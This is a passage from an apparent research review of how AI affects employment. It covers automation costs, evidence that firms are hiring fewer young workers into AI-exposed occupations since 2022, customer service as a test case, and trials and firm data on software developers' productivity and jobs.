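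The net effects were small. Within firms, employment in highly exposed occupations fell by about 3.1 per cent relative to the least exposed, but faster growth at the firms that adopted AI slightly more than offset this. The data mostly predate generative AI and miss firms that buy their AI from outside, so they are better evidence that concentration matters than of how large its effect is today. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with Hampole's, give the example of automatic telephone switching, which covered most of telephone operators' tasks and sharply reduced demand for them.

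### The expertise of the tasks that remain

Two occupations can lose the same number of tasks and still move in opposite directions if one loses its hardest tasks and the other its easiest. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares bookkeeping and accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both. Bookkeepers lost mostly their simpler tasks and kept work that needs training, while inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks and kept counting and stocking.

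| US occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Average hourly pay after inflation, 1980 | Average hourly pay after inflation, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain this through the supply of workers. When the remaining tasks need less expertise, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls. Fewer people qualify when those tasks need more expertise. Across 303 occupations, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations in the expertise required was associated with 5.1 per cent lower employment per decade, holding the number of tasks constant. Losing tasks also reduced employment, separately from the change in expertise.

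The formula leaves out this effect because it treats wages and the pool of qualified workers as fixed. But Autor and Thompson assume that the elasticity of demand is above 1 in every occupation. They acknowledge that bookkeeping jobs may have declined because customers needed only so much bookkeeping, which is what the formula would predict for an elasticity below 1. According to lecture slides from MIT (2026), the number of taxi drivers rose by 209 per cent between 2000 and 2018. Satellite navigation made it less important to know a city's streets, but ride-hailing apps also changed prices and the rules for entering the trade, so the lower need for expertise can't explain the whole rise.

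Employers can also change which tasks belong to a job. In the long-run version of Demirer and colleagues' model, employers weigh the cost of paying one worker for many skills against the time lost in handing work from person to person. AI can change this trade-off in favour of broader or narrower jobs. Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that studies which ignore such redesign can overestimate or underestimate the effect of exposure. The direction of the error can't be worked out from exposure scores, so the error has to be measured.

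### Is it worth automating?

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to estimate how often automating a task costs less than paying people to do it. It studied computer vision, software that interprets images, for tasks such as checking products for defects. According to The Decoder's *Visual AI may change the job market slower than expected*, 36 per cent of American jobs outside farming had at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8 per cent had one that was worth automating. The researchers estimated that the tasks worth automating account for 23 per cent of the wages paid for vision tasks, in a passage quoted in adigaskell's *Rethinking The Impact AI Might Have On Work*.

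Much of the obstacle was that individual firms had too few workers to justify the cost of a system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vision system costs $200,000 a year and replaces 5 per cent of the work of people who earn $60,000. It saves $3,000 per worker, so a firm needs 67 such workers to break even. Four firms with 20 workers each could cover the cost together, but none could alone. A supplier that sells one system to many customers can therefore make far more tasks worth automating. If each firm builds its own, the process would take decades even with costs falling by 20 per cent a year, according to one of the researchers, quoted by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

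*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a newer study of computer vision, models firms that can automate part of a task. The last gains in accuracy are so expensive that the cheapest choice is often to automate the easier cases and keep people for the rest. About 11 per cent of the pay for exposed vision work was worth automating at the level of single firms, and much more if a supplier served the whole economy. The two studies model the choice differently, so the fall from the earlier estimate of 23 per cent isn't evidence that automation has become less attractive.

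Language models have changed the costs, since one general model already serves millions of customers. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents running on two models that are now old cost $0.94 and $2.39. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, the agent that cost $2.39 per attempt would cost no more than the person, not counting the cost of checking its work. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, also found that agents were much cheaper and generally faster than people, but performed worse than junior workers.

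The price of the model also seems to matter little to businesses that already use AI. Anthropic (2025) found that its business customers used Claude more for tasks that cost more to run. Computing tasks dominated use, although they cost over 50 per cent more than sales tasks. The finding can't show what deters firms that aren't customers, and programmers' early enthusiasm for AI may explain part of it. Still, the vision estimates are a poor guide to how much language work is worth automating, and no comparable economy-wide estimate for language models and agents has replaced them.

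### If the share were known exactly

The table shows how far the forecast for the hypothetical developer's occupation moves when one input changes and the others stay at their original values. Those values are that AI touches half of working time and halves the time that work takes, everyone adopts it, the whole saving reaches the price, and the elasticity is 0.5. The ranges are judgements about what a forecaster might reasonably assume. The last row shows the effect of an error in the share of working time that AI touches.

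| Input | Range | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Price elasticity of demand | 0 to 1.5 | −25% to +15% |
| Time saved on the work AI touches | 13% to 100% | −3% to −29% |
| Part of that work on which employers use AI | 10% to 100% | −1% to −13% |
| Part of the saving that reaches the price | none to all | −25% to −13% |
| Share of working time AI touches | 40% to 60% | −11% to −16% |

The elasticity produces the widest range of results, and it is the only input here that can turn job losses into gains. It matters more as AI improves. If AI did all of the half of the work it touches, the same range of elasticities would give anything from a 50 per cent loss of jobs to a 41 per cent gain. Estimates exist for software firms, but an elasticity for one product or industry doesn't necessarily apply to every occupation involved in it.

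The next step is to estimate how much time AI saves. The lower end of the range comes from *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), which found productivity gains of 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments, equivalent to time savings of 13 to 23 per cent. The upper end is full automation. Most of the experiments tested simple tasks with older models, so they don't show where current agents fall in this range. Adoption matters nearly as much over a short period. If employers use AI for only a tenth of the work, even a correct long-run figure will be far too high for next year.

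Models of the whole economy have the same problem. *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) found that employment fell more in American regions that adopted more AI, but comparing regions can't show how total national employment changed. In Huang's model, when one more firm in every thousand adopts AI, the share of people in work changes by −0.20 to +0.15 percentage points, depending on how much money AI saves.

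## Employment in AI-exposed occupations since 2022

Time savings from AI can raise or lower the number of jobs, so only employment records can show which has happened since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most studies comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones find no clear fall in total employment in the exposed ones, but several find that employers are hiring fewer young people in them. Estimates of this decline in hiring vary widely, and economists disagree about how much of it is due to AI.

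### Payroll records

The best-known test, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses data from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. It covers the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The study sorts occupations into fifths by GPT-4's 2023 exposure ratings and tracks employment in each fifth by age.

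Across all ages, employment in these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The team found no evidence of economy-wide displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 fared very differently. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would have reached 110 per cent of its starting level instead of 89, so the shortfall is

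$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 0.19$$

or 19 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The same calculation on data to July 2025 gave 15 per cent. The first version of the paper reported 13 per cent, but from a regression that controlled for shocks to individual firms, so comparing it with the 19 per cent overstates how fast the gap has grown.

The 19 per cent gap isn't a count of lost jobs, because a young person who becomes a care assistant instead of an office clerk both lowers employment in the more exposed occupations and raises it in the less exposed ones. Workers aged 22 to 25 are also less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. The 21-point difference in growth therefore amounts to less than 1.2 per cent of these firms' 2022 workforce.

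Most of the gap comes from differences in hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations. Widespread layoffs in exposed jobs would have raised the rate there. Base pay changed little, but the records exclude bonuses and company shares.

### National surveys

The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked it against the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only 2 points less in the survey, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero.

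The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows employment of young workers growing faster in exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey may explain some of this difference. The gap therefore looks real in white-collar industries, but the 19 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole economy.

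Anthropic used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and among workers in occupations that score zero. The difference between the two groups' rates has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. The test could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in the exposed group's rate relative to the other group's, so it would have caught a white-collar recession that doubled the exposed group's rate from 3 to 6 per cent. It could easily have missed a rise of half a point.

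Unemployment is also a poor measure of what happens to people looking for a first job, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. Anthropic therefore counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs each month. Their rate of entry into the most exposed occupations averaged 14 per cent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, relative to entry into unexposed ones. The result is barely statistically significant, and some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to college. Anthropic found no such fall among workers over 25.

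Dominski, Boes and Lee used the same survey up to June 2026 in the November 2026 version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. Three language models rated each occupation's exposure at four stages of AI, from before chatbots to agents. The researchers then tested whether employment fell between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026 in occupations whose scores rose more. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, roughly the difference between an average office job and an average computer job, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent. Total employment fell by 1.9 per cent, which isn't statistically significant.

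These two results are consistent. Workers under 30 make up about a quarter of employment in exposed occupations, so an 8 per cent fall among them would reduce the total by about 2 per cent. The survey is too small to distinguish a change of that size from zero. Studies that measure only total employment in an occupation can therefore report stability even if employment among young workers is falling.

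Several studies have found little or no sign that AI has reduced employment. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found no significant change in job advertisements or layoffs in exposed occupations, although the American workers they surveyed put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20 per cent on average. They cite Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) as evidence of limited overall effects on employment and wages. Broady and colleagues found that employment and wages grew from 2019 to 2024 in the occupations where Microsoft's chatbot data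 suggest AI is most useful.

Flows into and out of work are more revealing than totals. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined the 2023 ratings with a measure of adoption, the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Workers who score high on both still have lower unemployment than others because they seldom lose their jobs. But since ChatGPT's release, their chances of finding a new job have fallen more than other workers', while their risk of losing one has changed about as much as everyone else's. Ahn and Carollo estimate that this has raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that persists when the economy is neither booming nor in recession, by about 0.2 percentage points, or one person in 500 in the labour force. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain, and they also report recent signs that job-finding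 is recovering among the exposed group.

The studies disagree about which young workers are affected. In an analysis of CPS data by Dominski and colleagues, the number of workers under 30 without a degree fell by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation of AI exposure. The estimated fall for young graduates was about 3 per cent, but the true figure could easily be zero. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. Their initial earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Both findings could be right, because the CPS estimate for young graduates is imprecise enough to include a fall of nearly 10 per cent. The CPS analysis also counts workers in each occupation, so it doesn't measure what graduates earn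 if they take a different job.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and tax

Three other changes around the time of ChatGPT's release could each have reduced hiring in AI-exposed jobs, which makes the effect of AI hard to isolate. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and technology companies were starting to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A tax change that took effect that year also stopped American companies from immediately deducting the full cost of research, including software development.

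Comparing workers within the same firm helps separate the effect of AI from shocks that hit whole firms. Suppose a software company employs 80 young people in exposed jobs and 20 in other jobs, and a supermarket chain employs 20 and 80. Higher interest rates make the software company cut both groups by a fifth, while the supermarket cuts nobody. Exposed employment across the two firms falls from 100 to 84, and other employment from 100 to 96. The 12-point gap could be mistaken for an effect of AI, but within each firm the two groups changed by the same percentage.

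Firm-by-time controls make this correction for thousands of firms at once. If $n_{fgt}$ is the number of young workers in firm $f$ and exposure group $g$ in month $t$, the model is

$$E[n_{fgt}]=\exp(a_{ft}+b_{fg}+c_{gt})$$

$a_{ft}$ captures anything that changes the firm's whole young workforce by the same proportion in a given month, $b_{fg}$ captures the firm's usual mix of jobs, and $c_{gt}$, the estimate of interest, is the remaining change in each exposure group. The model can't correct for a shock that hits only some jobs in a firm, such as a cancelled software project. It also removes any effect of AI that is spread evenly across a firm's staff.

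The estimates of 13 per cent in the first ADP paper and 16 per cent in the next version came from this kind of model. Estimates with data to June 2026 still show a decline for young workers in exposed jobs, but their precision depends on which firms are in the sample. Better matching of job titles to occupations also changed these estimates more than it changed the simple comparison. The within-firm evidence is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025.

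Another check is a placebo period, in which researchers run the same comparison on years when AI couldn't have had the effect. Dominski and colleagues compared late 2021 to mid-2022 with the same quarters three years earlier. Each standard deviation of later increase in an occupation's AI exposure was associated with a 0.7 per cent fall in its young workers, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This makes a long-running decline unlikely, but the margin of error allows an earlier fall of nearly 5 per cent. A placebo period also can't rule out a new cause that arrived at the same time as AI, so the effect of interest rates has to be tested separately.

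Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore controlled for several features of occupations. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, in ADP firms tracked since 2018. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap, November 2022 to June 2026 (percentage points) | 95% range |
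|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

The interest-rate row is weaker evidence than it seems, because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. The timing is better evidence, since the gap kept widening as interest rates levelled off and then fell.

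The timing is also evidence against explaining the decline as a simple correction after the pandemic. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed group up to mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. By November 2022 it was back to roughly its 2018–19 position, where a correction should have stopped, and it has fallen about 17 points further since. But the decline began before ChatGPT, and in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), Morgan Frank and co-authors argue that the market for these jobs was already weakening earlier in 2022.

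The tax change is the easiest of the three to dismiss as the main cause. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms or computer occupations, the gap hardly changed. The tax change also applied only in the United States, but Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, in *Across the Atlantic*, found declines of similar size among early-career workers in large American and European firms after controlling for firm-level shocks. Evidence from Europe is mixed, however. Dominski and colleagues cite three studies of Nordic administrative records that found little effect on young workers.

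Remote work may matter more. It makes inexperienced staff harder to train, and the jobs people can do from home are often ones AI can help with. When Dominski and colleagues controlled for each occupation's level of telework and how it had changed, the 8 per cent fall among under-30s shrank to about 5 per cent and was only marginally significant.

Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates reduces the ADP estimate most, to a gap of 9 points. This smaller gap is the better estimate if the pandemic damaged the prospects of young graduates in general. But AI is especially good at the written-down knowledge that schools and universities teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of the early studies, calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That is a fair judgment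 about the cause, but the slowdown in hiring young people has now appeared in several independent data sets.

### Does the choice of score matter?

Some employment estimates change sign when a different exposure score is used, but the result for young workers is more consistent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison with five other scores, including the AIOE and Microsoft's chatbot-based measure. With each one, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 per cent. Dominski and colleagues' estimate of about 8 per cent rose to roughly 10 per cent with the 2023 ratings and 9 per cent with the language-model version of the AIOE. Both of those scores predate most of the employment changes, so hindsight can't explain the result.

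The scores may still agree only because they all pick out office work. Dominski and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations only with others in the same major group, such as clerical jobs with other clerical jobs. The fall among under-30s was then slightly larger, at around 9 per cent. This estimate has a wide margin of error because about three-quarters of the variation in exposure is between major groups, which leaves only a quarter to compare within them. It is still the best evidence that the scores capture more than office work.

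Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Claude's logs from early 2025 to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in handed-over use, and the effect shrank with age. Collaborative use was not linked to lower employment, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slight growth. Interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. The logs over-represent programmers, but later logs that include business traffic gave a similar figure of 8 per cent.

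### Customer service as a test case

Customer service representatives are a good test of the exposure scores because language-model indices generally rate the job as highly exposed, and it ranks second only to programming in Anthropic's logs. Many people do the job, and they often enter it without a degree. However, employers can move the work abroad, which complicates the test.

The exposure scores were right about the direction of employment change in the United States. Customer service accounts for about a quarter of the fall among under-30s that Dominski and colleagues measured, while all computer and mathematical occupations account for 2 per cent. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that in ADP's records employment fell among young customer service workers but held steady or grew among older ones. A single exposure score for the occupation couldn't have predicted that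 difference between age groups.

American figures alone can't show whether AI took over the work or employers moved it abroad, but global figures help. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that call-centre employment worldwide, after growing for more than a decade, had fallen 5.3 per cent from its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries. If employers had only moved the work abroad, the world total would have stayed about the same.

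Some call-centre work probably moved to the Philippines. The industry association there says that contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. The association has reason to emphasise growth, and its figure includes back-office work such as bookkeeping, so it doesn't prove that call-centre jobs increased. But the industry evidently didn't collapse while global call-centre employment was falling. A forecaster who applied one exposure score for customer service to every country would have missed this difference.

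The global decline is also weak evidence of how much of the job AI can do. Under the formula $(1-sc)^{1-e}$ for the change in jobs, employment would fall by about 5.3 per cent if AI saved 5 per cent of working time and demand for customer support didn't respond to its price. It would fall by about the same amount if AI saved 10 per cent and the price elasticity of demand was 0.5, or if AI saved 20 per cent and the elasticity was 0.75. The true saving could be larger still, because employment would probably have kept growing without AI.

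### Direction, age and size

The 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues predicted the direction of employment changes fairly well, and this was a real test because the ratings were produced before most of the changes happened. In the ADP data, about 60 per cent of the least exposed fifth of occupations employed more 22- to 25-year-olds in June 2026 than in November 2022, compared with about 30 per cent of the most exposed fifth. A prediction that the most exposed occupations would not add young workers would therefore have been right about seven times in ten.

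The age pattern came from the employment records, not from the exposure scores. Forecasters can now reasonably expect employers to hire fewer young people into exposed clerical and customer-facing jobs, and experienced workers to be affected later or less. Economists' explanation, that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained on the job, is plausible, but the evidence for it is only suggestive.

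The size of the effect is much harder to forecast. The estimate for young workers in the ADP data is 18 or 8 points, depending on the controls, and over a shorter period the gap in the census survey is near zero. Dominski and colleagues estimated a fall of about 3 per cent for the three years to the end of 2025 and about 8 per cent for the three years to early 2026, both with wide margins of error. About two-fifths of their headline estimate comes from less exposed occupations, such as nursing, in which the number of young workers held up or grew.

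Employment would have to fall much faster than it has for forecasts of very large losses to come true. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (cited in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). Employment in those jobs would have to fall by about 13 per cent a year to halve in that time. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, a rough match for those jobs, it has fallen by about 3 per cent a year since late 2022. But most of that period predates the widespread use of AI agents at work, which Dominski and colleagues date to January 2026, so the past rate is weak evidence about the next few years.

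## Software work: forecasts, productivity and employment

Software is the best test of these forecasts because AI is more advanced in programming than in other office work and employers adopted it early. Software jobs have some of the highest AI exposure scores, official projections show developers' employment growing quickly, and Anthropic's chief executive predicted that AI would soon write nearly all code. These forecasts are about different quantities, so the accuracy of one is weak evidence for the others.

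### What forecasters expected

In *AI and Coder Employment*, the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) studied the American occupations that depend most on programming, which accounted for about 3.7 per cent of jobs in 2022. They call these workers "coders". The 2023 task ratings put 99.5 per cent of coders in the most exposed fifth of the workforce, and a measure built from Claude conversations put 98.2 per cent there. This agreement is unusual, since across all occupations the two measures agree on only about half of the workers in the top fifth.

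O\*NET, the official database of job tasks, gives software developers no rating for programming skill. Crane and Soto's estimate of that rating from the listed tasks was low because many of the tasks concern designing software and meeting clients. They counted developers as coders anyway, after checking how workers describe their own duties. An automatable share calculated from the official list is therefore based on a job with less coding than most developers do.

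The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that the number of software developers will rise by 15.8 per cent, from 1,693,800 in 2024 to 1,961,400 in 2034. That is five times the growth rate for all occupations. The BLS projects a fall of about 6 per cent for computer programmers, a separate and much smaller occupation whose members mostly write code to other people's designs.

The BLS treats AI as one reason the number of developers will grow, since firms need people to build and install AI systems. It also assumes that technology will change the economy at its historical pace, and warns that its methods "are not designed to account for rapid change". The 15.8 per cent forecast assumes that AI will resemble earlier technology, so it isn't evidence for that assumption.

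Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a much bolder forecast in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how the parts should fit together, but he expected AI to take over that work eventually.

### AI's share of the code

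Amodei's deadlines passed in September 2025 and March 2026. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, said in April 2026 that AI generated 65 per cent of its new code. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that about 4 per cent of commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, came from Claude Code. That figure covers a single tool and presumably misses AI-written code that developers commit under their own names. Neither figure describes the whole industry, but they suggest that AI was not writing 90 per cent of the industry's code by Amodei's deadlines, even if some AI companies came close.

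Even a correct forecast of AI's share of the code wouldn't have been a forecast about jobs. The hypothetical developer spends 10 of 40 weekly hours writing code. If AI wrote 90 per cent of that code, and prompting and checking took no time, the developer would save 9 hours, or about 23 per cent of the week. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper that found coding took 9 to 61 per cent of developers' time, depending on the study. Across that range, having AI write 90 per cent of the code would save at most 8 to 55 per cent of the week.

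AI also changes how much code there is. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimated that developers who adopted three generations of AI tools ended up with 17.3 times as many lines of code as before. If they still typed as many lines by hand as before, AI would have written 16.3 of every 17.3 lines, or 94 per cent, which would meet Amodei's threshold. But the paper estimated that they produced only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions for users).

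AI's share of code also depends on when it is measured. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions by open-source developers, in which the developers committed only 44 per cent of the code that agents produced. If AI generates 90 of every 100 lines, and developers keep 44 per cent of those lines and all of their own, AI's share of the code they keep is 80 per cent.

### Timing developers with and without AI

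*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that measured time savings directly. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's early-2025 models. The developers reported their own times, including time spent responding to reviewers, and most recorded their screens.

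The developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economists had forecast a 39 per cent cut, and machine-learning experts 38 per cent.

The slowdown applies to a narrow case, and its confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and only 44 per cent of them had used Cursor before. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, developers with AI finished a coding task 56 per cent faster, but the task was to build a very basic web server, and similar code was probably common in the AI models' training data.

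The failed forecasts have wider implications than the slowdown, because the 2023 exposure ratings are also judgements made without timing the work. In the trial, people who knew the work very well misjudged the direction of the effect both before and after doing the tasks. A rating from someone who has never done the job deserves no more confidence than those estimates, at least on the size of the saving.

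METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI (with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The new recruits' tasks took 4 per cent less time with AI (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so the trial alone can't establish that AI saved time.

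METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because the study missed the people and tasks that gain most from AI. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

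A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI saves 5 per cent of the time on eight of them and 80 per cent on the other two. The true saving is 20 per cent. If the developer withholds those two tasks from the trial, the measured saving is 5 per cent.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall, 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. Developers' forecasts therefore seem somewhat useful for identifying the tasks on which AI helps, even though the forecasts in the first trial were far too optimistic about the size of the effect.

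People's own estimates have risen much faster than the measured ones. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the measure. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they had the first trial in mind.

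In that trial, developers believed that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents made an error of the same size, the threefold speed-up they reported was really about twofold. There is no particular reason to expect the same error with newer tools, but a twofold speed-up would still be much larger than any METR has measured.

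### Why more code hasn't meant much more software

Employers care about finished software, and time saved on one task may not lead to more of it. Economists use "pass-through" to mean the part of a time saving that affects a firm's output or staffing. Chen and Stratton (2026) measured pass-through in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records cover code, project tickets, calendars and AI use, and come from Jellyfish, which makes software that helps companies track their engineering teams.

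The study uses difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI tools earlier with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Chen and Stratton argue that the firms would have followed similar paths without the tools, because adoption dates depend partly on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take. But firms that were about to grow may have hurried through those steps.

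Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests (sets of changes that a developer submits for review) by 23 per cent. The firms also resolved slightly more tickets (a ticket is resolved once its code is in live use) and completed slightly more projects, but neither increase was statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12 per cent. The ticket count would miss a gain if tickets had become larger, but the researchers found no change in how long a typical ticket should take an engineer.

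Code review limited the gains from agents. After firms adopted them, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and more changes needed revision. In the hypothetical week, halving the time for writing code saves 5 hours. But if there are 23 per cent more changes and each takes 25 per cent longer to review, the 4 hours of code review grow to about 6.2. The net saving is then 2.8 hours, a pass-through of little more than half.

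Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents had 180 per cent more commits, 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate the gains, so the researchers tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI.

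Their explanation is that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes at each stage. A simplified, one-stage version of the model shows how much this matters:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 X^{-3}+\tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

$X$ is the amount of code, $H$ is the reviewing and releasing work people complete, and $Y$ is finished software. All three start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from the study's estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration.

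In this model, if the amount of code rises to 2.8 times its old level, as commits did, finished software rises by only 24 per cent. If people also became twice as productive at reviewing and releasing, finished software would rise to 2.27 times its old level. Without that improvement, even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 26 per cent. Once code is plentiful, the model's forecast of finished software therefore depends almost entirely on what happens to review.

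Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in all of them except SourceForge, where it changed little, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet. The data leave out software that companies build for their own use.

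### What the savings imply for jobs

The employment formula, $(1-sc)^{1-e}$, converts these results into changes in the number of jobs. For the trials and the survey, the table assumes that AI affects half of the working week, the same share as for the hypothetical developer. The results for firms and for GitHub already describe finished output, so the table applies them to the whole job and assumes that developers' hours don't change.

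| Evidence | Hours per unit of software | Jobs if elasticity is 0.5 | Jobs if elasticity is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial: 19% slower | +10% | +5% | −4% |
| Second trial, new recruits: 4% less time | −2% | −1% | +1% |
| Second trial, returning developers: 18% less time | −9% | −5% | +5% |
| Firms with agents: at most 12% more output | −11% | −6% | +6% |
| GitHub: 30% more releases | −23% | −12% | +14% |
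| Survey: three times as fast | −33% | −18% | +22% |

Excluding self-reports, the measured effects imply between a 12 per cent loss of jobs and a 14 per cent gain. Using the 180 per cent rise in commits instead of the rise in releases would widen that range to between a 40 per cent loss and a 67 per cent gain. Choosing the wrong measure of output can therefore distort an employment forecast more than the differences between the studies do.

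### Employment of developers and programmers

Crane and Soto tracked coders in the Current Population Survey up to early 2026 and found that their employment kept growing after ChatGPT's release, but much more slowly than before.

| Industries | Coders' annual growth before ChatGPT | Coders' annual growth since |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Industries where more than 10% of workers are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% |
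| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% |

Some of this slowdown happened because the industries that employ coders slowed down. To remove that part, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of coders in its workforce as it grew or shrank. Since ChatGPT's release, actual employment has fallen behind this benchmark by about 3 per cent a year, a total shortfall of roughly 9 per cent. But the gap began to open during the pandemic, so AI may not be the only cause.

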